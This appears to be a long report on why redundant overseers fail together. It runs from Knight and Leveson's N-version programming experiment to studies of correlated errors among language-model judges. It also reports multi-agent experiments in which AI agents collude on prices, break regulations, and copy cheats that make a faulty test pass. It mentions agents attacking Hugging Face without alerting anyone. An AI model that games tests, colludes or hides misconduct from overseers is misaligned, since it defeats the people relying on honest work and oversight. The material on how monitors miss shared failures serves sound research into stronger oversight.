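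This depended on the versions failing independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle), and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

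Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before they started because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson were looking for.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs rarely failed. Six never did, the average failure rate was about 0.07%, and the worst program failed on less than 1% of inputs.

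If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The relative gap is far wider for three or more programs, which would be expected to fail together on less than one input but did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two California programs failed on the same 71, so similar teaching at one university does not explain the shared failures.

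The programs had 45 faults between them, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, so borderline cases came out differently. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero at one point but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

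Voting still helped. Groups of three programs that decided by majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, between fifteen and twenty times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

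### The dispute with the advocates

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, rejected the experiment's relevance, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had run a small class project, not N-version programming, which requires strict rules for development, communication and testing. Avizienis thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

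The critics also had a conflicting result from a UCLA study, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of Kelly's experiments, for example, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although Knight and Leveson accepted that he may have chosen difficult inputs. They had also isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA, and some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart.

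Knight and Leveson's best reply is that the UCLA team looked for identical faults in the code and did not test whether the versions failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail together because of quite different faults. In their own experiment, faults that caused joint failures sometimes lay in unrelated parts of the programs. AI overseers can also fail together for different reasons. One might miss a deleted test because it trusts the log and another because it never opens the folder, so neither reports the deletion to the supervisor.

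The critics also took the length of UCLA's specification, 64 pages compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, as a sign that the UCLA task left more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson thought it left less, because much of the extra text specified which algorithms and variables to use. Their own specification described what the program should do and left the method to the students.

Joseph objected that versions that fail together can mislead a vote only if they all give the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any majority of failures. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. The objection is even weaker for overseers who must judge an action either allowed or forbidden, because any two who are wrong about the same action will have given the same answer.

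Later evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. A study led by NASA produced twenty programs at four universities, with methods close to UCLA's, and again found that the versions did not fail independently. Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the published account, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). The effect was much milder than in the 1986 experiment. According to figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, groups of three failed at least about twice as often as independence would predict, compared with thirty to forty times as often in 1986. How strongly versions fail together evidently varies a great deal from task to task. The argument continued for years, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005) still described the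 correlation of faults as debatable.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that program failures were not independent for their particular problem. They objected to relying on N-version programming for extremely high reliability in systems such as aircraft, but they did not say it was useless.

### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

The students need not have copied from each other for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that joint failures are to be expected even when nobody copies, because some inputs are harder than others.

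Consider all the programs that people might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input that almost every program fails on has a θ near 1. Suppose we choose two programs at random and give both the same random input.

1. For a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Since the two choices are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)².
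2. Averaged over all the inputs that might arrive, the probability that both fail is E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so the probability that both fail is

E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance adds to this probability unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in practice. Although the two programs fail independently on any particular input, they fail together across all inputs more often than independence would predict. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

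The formula applies to the five mediocre overseers from the start of the report, who each miss 40% of misconduct. Suppose 30% of cases fool every overseer, and each overseer independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4 of all cases, as before. For two overseers, E[θ]² is 0.16 and the variance is about 0.154, so both miss the same case about 31% of the time. Once one overseer has missed a case, the chance that a second misses it rises from 40% to about 79%.

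All five miss a case with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)⁵, which is 30%. Under independence it would be 1%.

| Rule for an alarm | Detection rate if misses are independent | Detection rate if 30% of cases fool everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overseer alone | 60% | 60% |
| Either of two | 84% | 69% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 70% |
| Any one of twenty | over 99.9% | 70% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 68% |

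A second overseer helps, but adding more gains almost nothing. The best alarm rule also changes. If misses were independent, letting any one of five overseers raise the alarm would catch far more misconduct than requiring three, but here it catches only two percentage points more. It also produces nearly 200 times as many false alarms, if those are still independent at 5% per overseer. A company that wrongly assumed independent misses would probably choose this worse rule.

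Eckhardt and Lee worked through similar examples for majority voting among programs. In one, each program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a system that fails less than once in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough, but with the variation in difficulty that they assumed, the system needs seventeen. As with Condorcet's juries, adding versions can make the system less reliable on inputs that most of them get wrong. In another example, seven versions did best, and larger groups did slightly worse.

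### When deliberate diversity helps

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, everyone works in the same general way, so everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by different methods. Method A has its own difficulty θ_A for each input and method B has θ_B, so a program of each kind will both fail with probability

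E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose half of the misconduct at the payment company consists of deleted files and the other half of misleading messages. Overseers that inspect folders miss 10% of the deletions and 70% of the misleading messages. For overseers that read messages, these rates are reversed, so any single overseer misses 40% of all misconduct. Two folder inspectors both miss 25% of it, since 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.25, and so do two message readers. A folder inspector and a message reader both miss only 7% (0.1 × 0.7), which is less than the 16% (0.4²) expected if their misses were independent.

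Because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the two unmixed pairs do on average. But if one method is much better than the other, two overseers that both use the better method may still beat a mixed pair. For example, if method A misses 10% of every kind of misconduct and method B misses 50%, two overseers using A both miss 1% of misconduct, while the overseers in a mixed pair both miss 5%.

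Airbus required its teams to differ in this way for the flight-control software of the A320. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that help expose mistakes in the requirements. Keeping overseers apart likewise limits the conversations that could expose mistakes in the rules they apply.

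### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming was mostly confined to safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have revived interest in it by making extra versions cheap. Extra overseers are cheap too. A company can add a second or a tenth AI reviewer in an afternoon, so it needs to know how different the available models are.

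In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, the two chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 13%, since most of those questions have ten options. On the second leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks.

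Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points. Increasing one model's accuracy by a standard deviation, a typical difference between models, raised agreement by more than five. A model sold by Google and one sold by a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking them. A company that buys from two developers may therefore get less variety than it thinks.

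The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would coincide. Even with a better baseline, agreement between wrong answers doesn't measure how often the models are wrong on the same questions, which is what matters for a verdict with only two options.

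Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes accuracy into account. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, they have covered half the distance between chance and perfect agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. In general, similarity is

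(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to the simpler measure above, so a company could use it on overseers' verdicts.

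Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because good models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. But when the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

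Kim and colleagues found the same kind of leniency and explain that it can arise because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct when another model gives it. This requires no loyalty or agreement between the models. An AI overseer could similarly approve a bad decision because it would have made the same one. Both studies also found that errors become more alike as models improve, so better overseers may miss fewer cases, but the cases they miss may overlap more.

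Models from different developers also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

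The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Two forecasters who always said 50% would each be off by 0.5, in a direction set by the outcome, so their errors on the same events would be perfectly correlated. The figures for humans come from a different source and may not be comparable.

### Measurements from 2026

Most of the models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. Measurements on newer models generally support the same conclusion, with one encouraging exception.

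*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests AI judges that choose the better of two replies. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07. On a set of safety comparisons, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges lost most of their accuracy advantage over the open-weight judges but still shared more of their errors.

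Correlations between pairs of models may not show how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% of each set. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, but a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicts a far lower rate. The observed rate still exceeded the prediction when the researchers kept only one model from each developer. These shared failures resemble the block of cases in the worked example above that fools every overseer. Such a block limits what any number of overseers can catch, and an average correlation can hide it.

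The same problem occurs with yes-or-no questions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about features of the world's writing systems, so a supervisor who treated unanimity as proof would have accepted 172 wrong answers.

For numerical estimates, a simple formula converts a correlation into the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative. If n estimates all have correlation ρ with each other, averaging them is as good as averaging

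n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that made rough estimates of quantities, which makes thirty estimates worth about 1.65. Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty of them are worth only 1.1. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

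| Correlation | Where researchers found it | Worth of 5 | Worth of 20 | Limit for any number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Human forecasters (middle of the range) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.42 | Leading AI judges from different developers | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.59 | Small models estimating quantities | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | Three developers' models forecasting events | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

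The formula is about averages, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens when overseers raise separate alarms. The measurements also differ from oversight. They mostly concern quiz questions, estimates and forecasts, and even choosing the safer of two replies is a much smaller job than finding misconduct in a long record of work. Errors on misconduct could be less correlated if overseers look in different places, or more correlated because an agent may hide its misconduct in a way that would fool most readers. A company therefore cannot simply use the 0.42 or 0.77 from these studies in its own calculations.

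### Making overseers fail separately

The most obvious remedy is to use models from different developers, which protects against a flaw that one developer introduced into its own models. This seems to help less than expected with ordinary mistakes, since leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as models from the same developer. Mixing strong models with quite different ones looks more promising, even if the different ones are weaker.

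Suppose that a leading model misses 40% of misconduct and that the correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* carry over. If two such models from different developers were used together, about 26% of misconduct would get past both. Replacing one of them with an open-weight model that misses 50% would lower this to about 22%. The mixed pair would keep its advantage until the open-weight model missed 60%. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which a weak overseer may raise more often.

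Giving overseers different evidence probably helps more than giving them different developers. At the payment company, one overseer could read the log, another could inspect the folder, and a third could compare the refunds customers received with those in the log. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that overseers reading the same record are misled together, so the number of independent sources matters more than the number of votes.

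Some checks need no AI. A short program that compares today's list of tests with yesterday's would catch the deleted refund test every time, provided the agent could not alter the list, and it would not share a language model's misunderstandings. An AI or a person would still have to judge whether the deletion was justified. Engineers call the more general approach *functional diversity*. For example, an aircraft may carry instruments that measure its speed or altitude by different physical principles, so that one design mistake is less likely to affect them all.

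Human reviewers are another non-AI check, but they may be less independent of AI reviewers than they look, because language models learn from human writing and may inherit human mistakes. Spiro compared the topics on which human and model forecasters leaned too far towards "yes" or "no". For questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only five topics and the resemblance disappeared in a small sample of later questions.

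Whatever mixture it chooses, a company should measure how often all five overseers miss the same error. It can use the same planted errors that test a single reviewer and count how many get past all five. Out of twenty planted errors, about 0.2 would do so on average if each overseer independently missed 40%, compared with six if 30% of errors fooled everyone, so even a small trial should reveal a problem that large. It would reveal little about kinds of misconduct that the people planting the errors had not thought of.

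The company has to know the right answers in advance. Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s sometimes tested two programs by running both and assuming they were correct wherever they agreed. This method cannot find a mistake that both programs make. Testing a new AI overseer against the verdicts of an existing one likewise cannot find a mistake that both overseers make.

Knight and Leveson also suggested borrowing a practice from hardware designers, who look for ways that supposedly separate parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them. For overseers, this would mean studying the planted cases that every overseer missed and adding a check for that kind of case, since another general-purpose reviewer would probably miss them too.

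### A mistake in the text that everyone reads

All 27 programmers worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson took great care to get right. The programs' joint failures therefore show how often people can make mistakes together even when the specification is good. A misstated launch condition in the specification would have been worse, because every student who followed it would have written the same error into their program, and the vote would have been unanimous for the wrong answer.

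AI overseers that share a rulebook are in the same position. If the rulebook permits something it should forbid, θ is close to 1 for every such case, and using different developers, different evidence or more overseers does not lower it. An ambiguous rule can have the same effect, because models from different developers may misread it in the same way.

Some early researchers tried to protect against a bad specification by writing more than one. One group wrote two specifications independently and checked mathematically that they were consistent before programming began. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but the same person wrote all three, so a single misunderstanding could have reached every version. A company that wrote one rulebook and had an AI rephrase it for each overseer would get equally little protection. It would do better to have a second person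 write rules from the same aims and then look for cases where the two sets disagree.

Readers can also find mistakes in a text while working independently of each other. Knight and Leveson's students could not discuss the work with each other, but they could email questions to the organisers. When a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the organisers sent the correction to everyone.

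## Agents that share a rulebook or a record of work

A shared text helps agents oversee one another only if reading it changes what they do. Several research teams tested this in 2026 by giving agents a common rulebook or record of work and counting how often they broke the rules. Written rules sometimes had little effect until they were enforced, and many agents that could see a teammate's misconduct copied it instead of reporting it.

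### A rulebook with and without enforcement

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran two rival firms in a simulated market. Both firms made the same two products and decided each round how much of each to make, up to 100 units in all. A product's price fell as the firms' total output of it rose. Each model was told to maximise long-run profit. The models could not talk to each other, but each saw up to thirty rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes for itself.

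The firms could avoid competing if each made mostly one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers measured how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, then compared both with the levels they would expect from competing firms. They counted collusion as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than two and a half times the competitive level.

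They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

- **No rules.** The firms simply pursued profit.
- **A written prohibition.** Each firm's prompt included a notice that banned coordinating output, dividing the market by product and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions.
- **Public rules with monitoring and penalties.** A program checked the firms' output each round for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. A firm that went back to making both products could recover its good standing. Each firm could see the other's status.

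| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 50% | 71% |
| Written prohibition only | 44% | 69% |
| Public rules with monitoring and penalties | 6% | 24% |

The written prohibition reduced the number of runs with severe collusion only from 45 to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the prohibition, the average score on a scale from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe) fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs. Pairing different models did not reliably prevent collusion under any condition.

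The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Its notices also told firms to spread their output across both products, so clearer instructions may account for some of the improvement. The program fined firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm that found another way to keep prices high might have avoided both fines and a high collusion score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to get around fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms is very simple.

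The version that worked was also a form of single-point oversight. The firms could see each other's status, but neither reported the other, and one central program did all the detecting and punishing. The program used fixed calculations instead of a language model, so it could not share the firms' misjudgments. Fixed calculations could detect collusion in this market because it leaves a pattern in the numbers. A deleted refund test might leave one too, but a misleading message to a customer probably would not.

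Other pricing experiments give mixed results for written prohibitions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction not to collude pushed prices below the competitive level and close to cost. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents pay expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding another active competitor had the strongest effect.

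*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a model told to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93, while its profits fell. It seems to have become worse at pricing without becoming more competitive. Fines from a "Warden" agent lowered excess profit only from 44% of the monopoly level to 39%. Enforcement therefore isn't guaranteed to work either, and a company would have to test its own rules on its own models.

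### How the wording of a rule affects compliance

Part of the variation may come from the wording of the rules. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier for a simulated company. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" a certified supplier, without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%.

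Mentioning a weak penalty could reduce compliance. With the "requires" wording, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, about what the company would save by breaking the rule. With the vaguer wording and the same fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the user said the purchase was urgent.

The payment company should therefore write "agents must not change a test to make it pass" rather than "the company has a policy on tests". It should probably not tell agents that audits are rare, and it should expect more violations just before a deadline.

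News about other companies also affected compliance. With the vaguer wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after learning that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance in some models. A record of what happened to earlier offenders can therefore raise or lower compliance with a rulebook.

In 96% of about 6,700 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. An agent that read this reasoning would usually have clear evidence that the other agent knew about the regulation. But when the models that complied most often did commit a violation, they were no less likely than other models to leave the regulation unmentioned, so a generally obedient model may still be hard to audit.

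### Agents that criticise one another's messages

*ConstitutionMAS-EC*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests mutual criticism without a central enforcer. Its agents do different jobs, such as finding information, reasoning about it and verifying the result, but all follow the same five principles: honesty, collaboration, safety, efficiency and competence. When one agent proposes a message, the others check it against the principles. If they find a violation, the agent revises the message and they check it again, up to a fixed limit. The system also condenses the criticisms into "lessons learned" that guide later messages.

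The researchers tried this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Compared with other methods, it raised logical consistency by 20 percentage points on hard questions and halved the number of violations. Its answers were about as accurate, and it used 12.6% fewer tokens, apparently because the agents learned to write shorter messages.

This is a good result for distributed oversight, since peers did the checking and used fewer resources than the alternatives. But an agent answering factual questions has little to gain from breaking the rules. Two of the five principles, efficiency and competence, concern the quality of the work, so some of the violations may have been clumsy messages rather than misconduct. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that criticism improves the work of cooperative agents than that it would restrain a misaligned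 one.

An automated search may find better rules for a group than people would naturally write. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a program repeatedly changed the rulebook of six agents in a simulated society and kept the changes that worked. After 30 generations, the agents scored 123% higher than with principles written by people. The winning rules were specific, and agents that followed them needed to communicate much less because they could predict one another. Predictable behaviour should also make departures from the rules easier to notice, although the score measured how well the society did, not how well it detected misconduct.

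Letting agents agree on their own rules seems to work less well than giving them rules found by an outside search. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan) compared the two approaches in 180 simulation runs. The outside rules did better when the task required collective effort, but neither kind helped in trading between two parties.

### The faulty-test experiments

A record of work raises a different problem, because it contains whatever the agents did, including their misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents respond to such a record. Each was preregistered, with its design, main measure and predictions fixed before it began. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four-fifths used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

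Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change or bypass the tests, or to write code for particular test cases. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Honest agents therefore had two options, which were to hand in a correct program despite the failed test or to point out that the test was wrong. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever that test ran. A detection program flagged suspected cheats, and language models then checked the flagged cases without knowing which condition each agent was in.

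Agents in teams could also open a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because one test was wrong, the file labelled cheating code "accepted" and correct code "rejected".

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members got an empty file without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

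Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

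The first instance of cheating caused most of the harm. So at the payment company, a single log entry claiming that a refund fix had passed its tests might be enough to change how the other agents work, if they could see how its author got the fix to pass.

### Permission or instruction

An agent might copy a cheat because the label suggests that cheating is allowed, or because the code shows how to do it. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed what the file said about it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The label therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat when they knew it had been punished.

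The agents' explanations support the idea of permission, since they often mentioned that the team had accepted the approach before. Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a scale where 0 represents the model working alone and 1 represents the model after being told that it may cheat. The model scored 0.49 after it saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label made the difference.

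There is also good evidence that agents learn how to cheat from examples. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. In the team experiments, the cheat was the only example of code that passed, so agents looking for a working solution had no other example to follow.

### A reviewer that caught nearly every cheat

In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the file, 59 also cheated, although the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled "rejected".

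The reviewer's detection rate was above 99%, which is excellent by the standards of the earlier arithmetic. The workers used the same base model as the reviewer, so they could probably have recognised the cheat as cheating too. Catching misconduct evidently doesn't stop it if the overseer leaves the cheat where other agents can read it.

Still, the reviewer probably prevented a lot of cheating. About 34% of workers cheated after seeing its verdicts, compared with 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the earlier team experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the copying altogether.

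An "accepted" label can sway reviewers too. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. A company that wants an independent verdict should hide the test result until the reviewer has decided. Some of the strictest reviewers also rejected honest solutions.

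### How cheating spreads or dies out

To study larger groups, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

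Copying may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, without being shown a cheat. Cheating also depended on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network still contained a planted cheater.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition that determines whether cheating will spread when agents learn from earlier work that passed the tests. Suppose each agent reads *k* examples, and a small share *x* of all passing examples are cheats.

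1. The chance that an agent sees a cheat among its examples is about *kx*.
2. If it sees one, it submits a successful cheat of its own with probability θ, so about *kx*θ of new submissions are successful cheats.
3. If agents that see no cheats pass honestly with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the new passing examples is about *kx*θ/*u*.

Each round therefore multiplies the share of cheats by

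R = kθ/u.

Cheating spreads from a small beginning if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each agent reads five examples and, when just one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and the cheats soon disappear among the honest solutions. If only 30% pass, R is about 1.7 and the cheats take over.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers trained agents to cheat, then passed those agents' code along chains of other agents. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in some it increased. In some of these chains, the code also gained more comments justifying the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive.

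The formula also shows why the faulty-test task is close to a worst case. Honest code could never pass, so *u* was zero and no honest work could be labeled "accepted". Cheating should spread more slowly in most real tasks, because they have an honest solution. But companies sometimes give agents impossible tasks by mistake, and agents have the strongest incentive to delete a test in those cases.

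### Honest warnings

The shared channels that spread cheating can also carry warnings. In the networks, the planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted messages saying the test was faulty. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating with warnings, compared with 30% without. Each figure comes from only four networks, but smaller experiments found a larger effect. When a team's file showed one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

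This supports the most hopeful step in the argument for distributed oversight, that a single honest witness can make a large difference. With no message in the chat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. An honest warning reduced that number to 18, while the cheater's praise for its own approach left it almost unchanged at 53.

In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did so after the same warning about a cheat that the file had marked as accepted. A warning therefore has to arrive before the automatic check approves the cheat, which may be only seconds after the agent submits it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that letting honest agents reverse an acceptance may also help.

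The warning's location may also have mattered. In a separate experiment, an honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped work appeared in the shared file, above that agent's code. The note made almost no difference. With it, 78 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 81 of 84 did. The file marked the cheat as accepted, so timing may again have been part of the problem. A company could easily also post such notes in a team chat and send them to the supervisor.

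Some of the effect may come from telling agents that the test is broken. When the file itself included this information, copying fell by about half for GPT-4.1 (86% to 44%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (61% to 32%), but GPT-5.6 Luna still copied 81% of the time, down from 95%. The system's operator can tell agents this without waiting for an honest agent to discover it.

Vaid arranged for the honest agents to post warnings, so the experiments show the effect of warnings but not how often agents would post them on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared a message board while they attacked Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human.

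### Models that report and models that copy

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule in every case and, without any prompting from its teammates, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Its true failure rate is therefore probably below 4%. All five OpenAI models and both open models that Vaid tested cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat.

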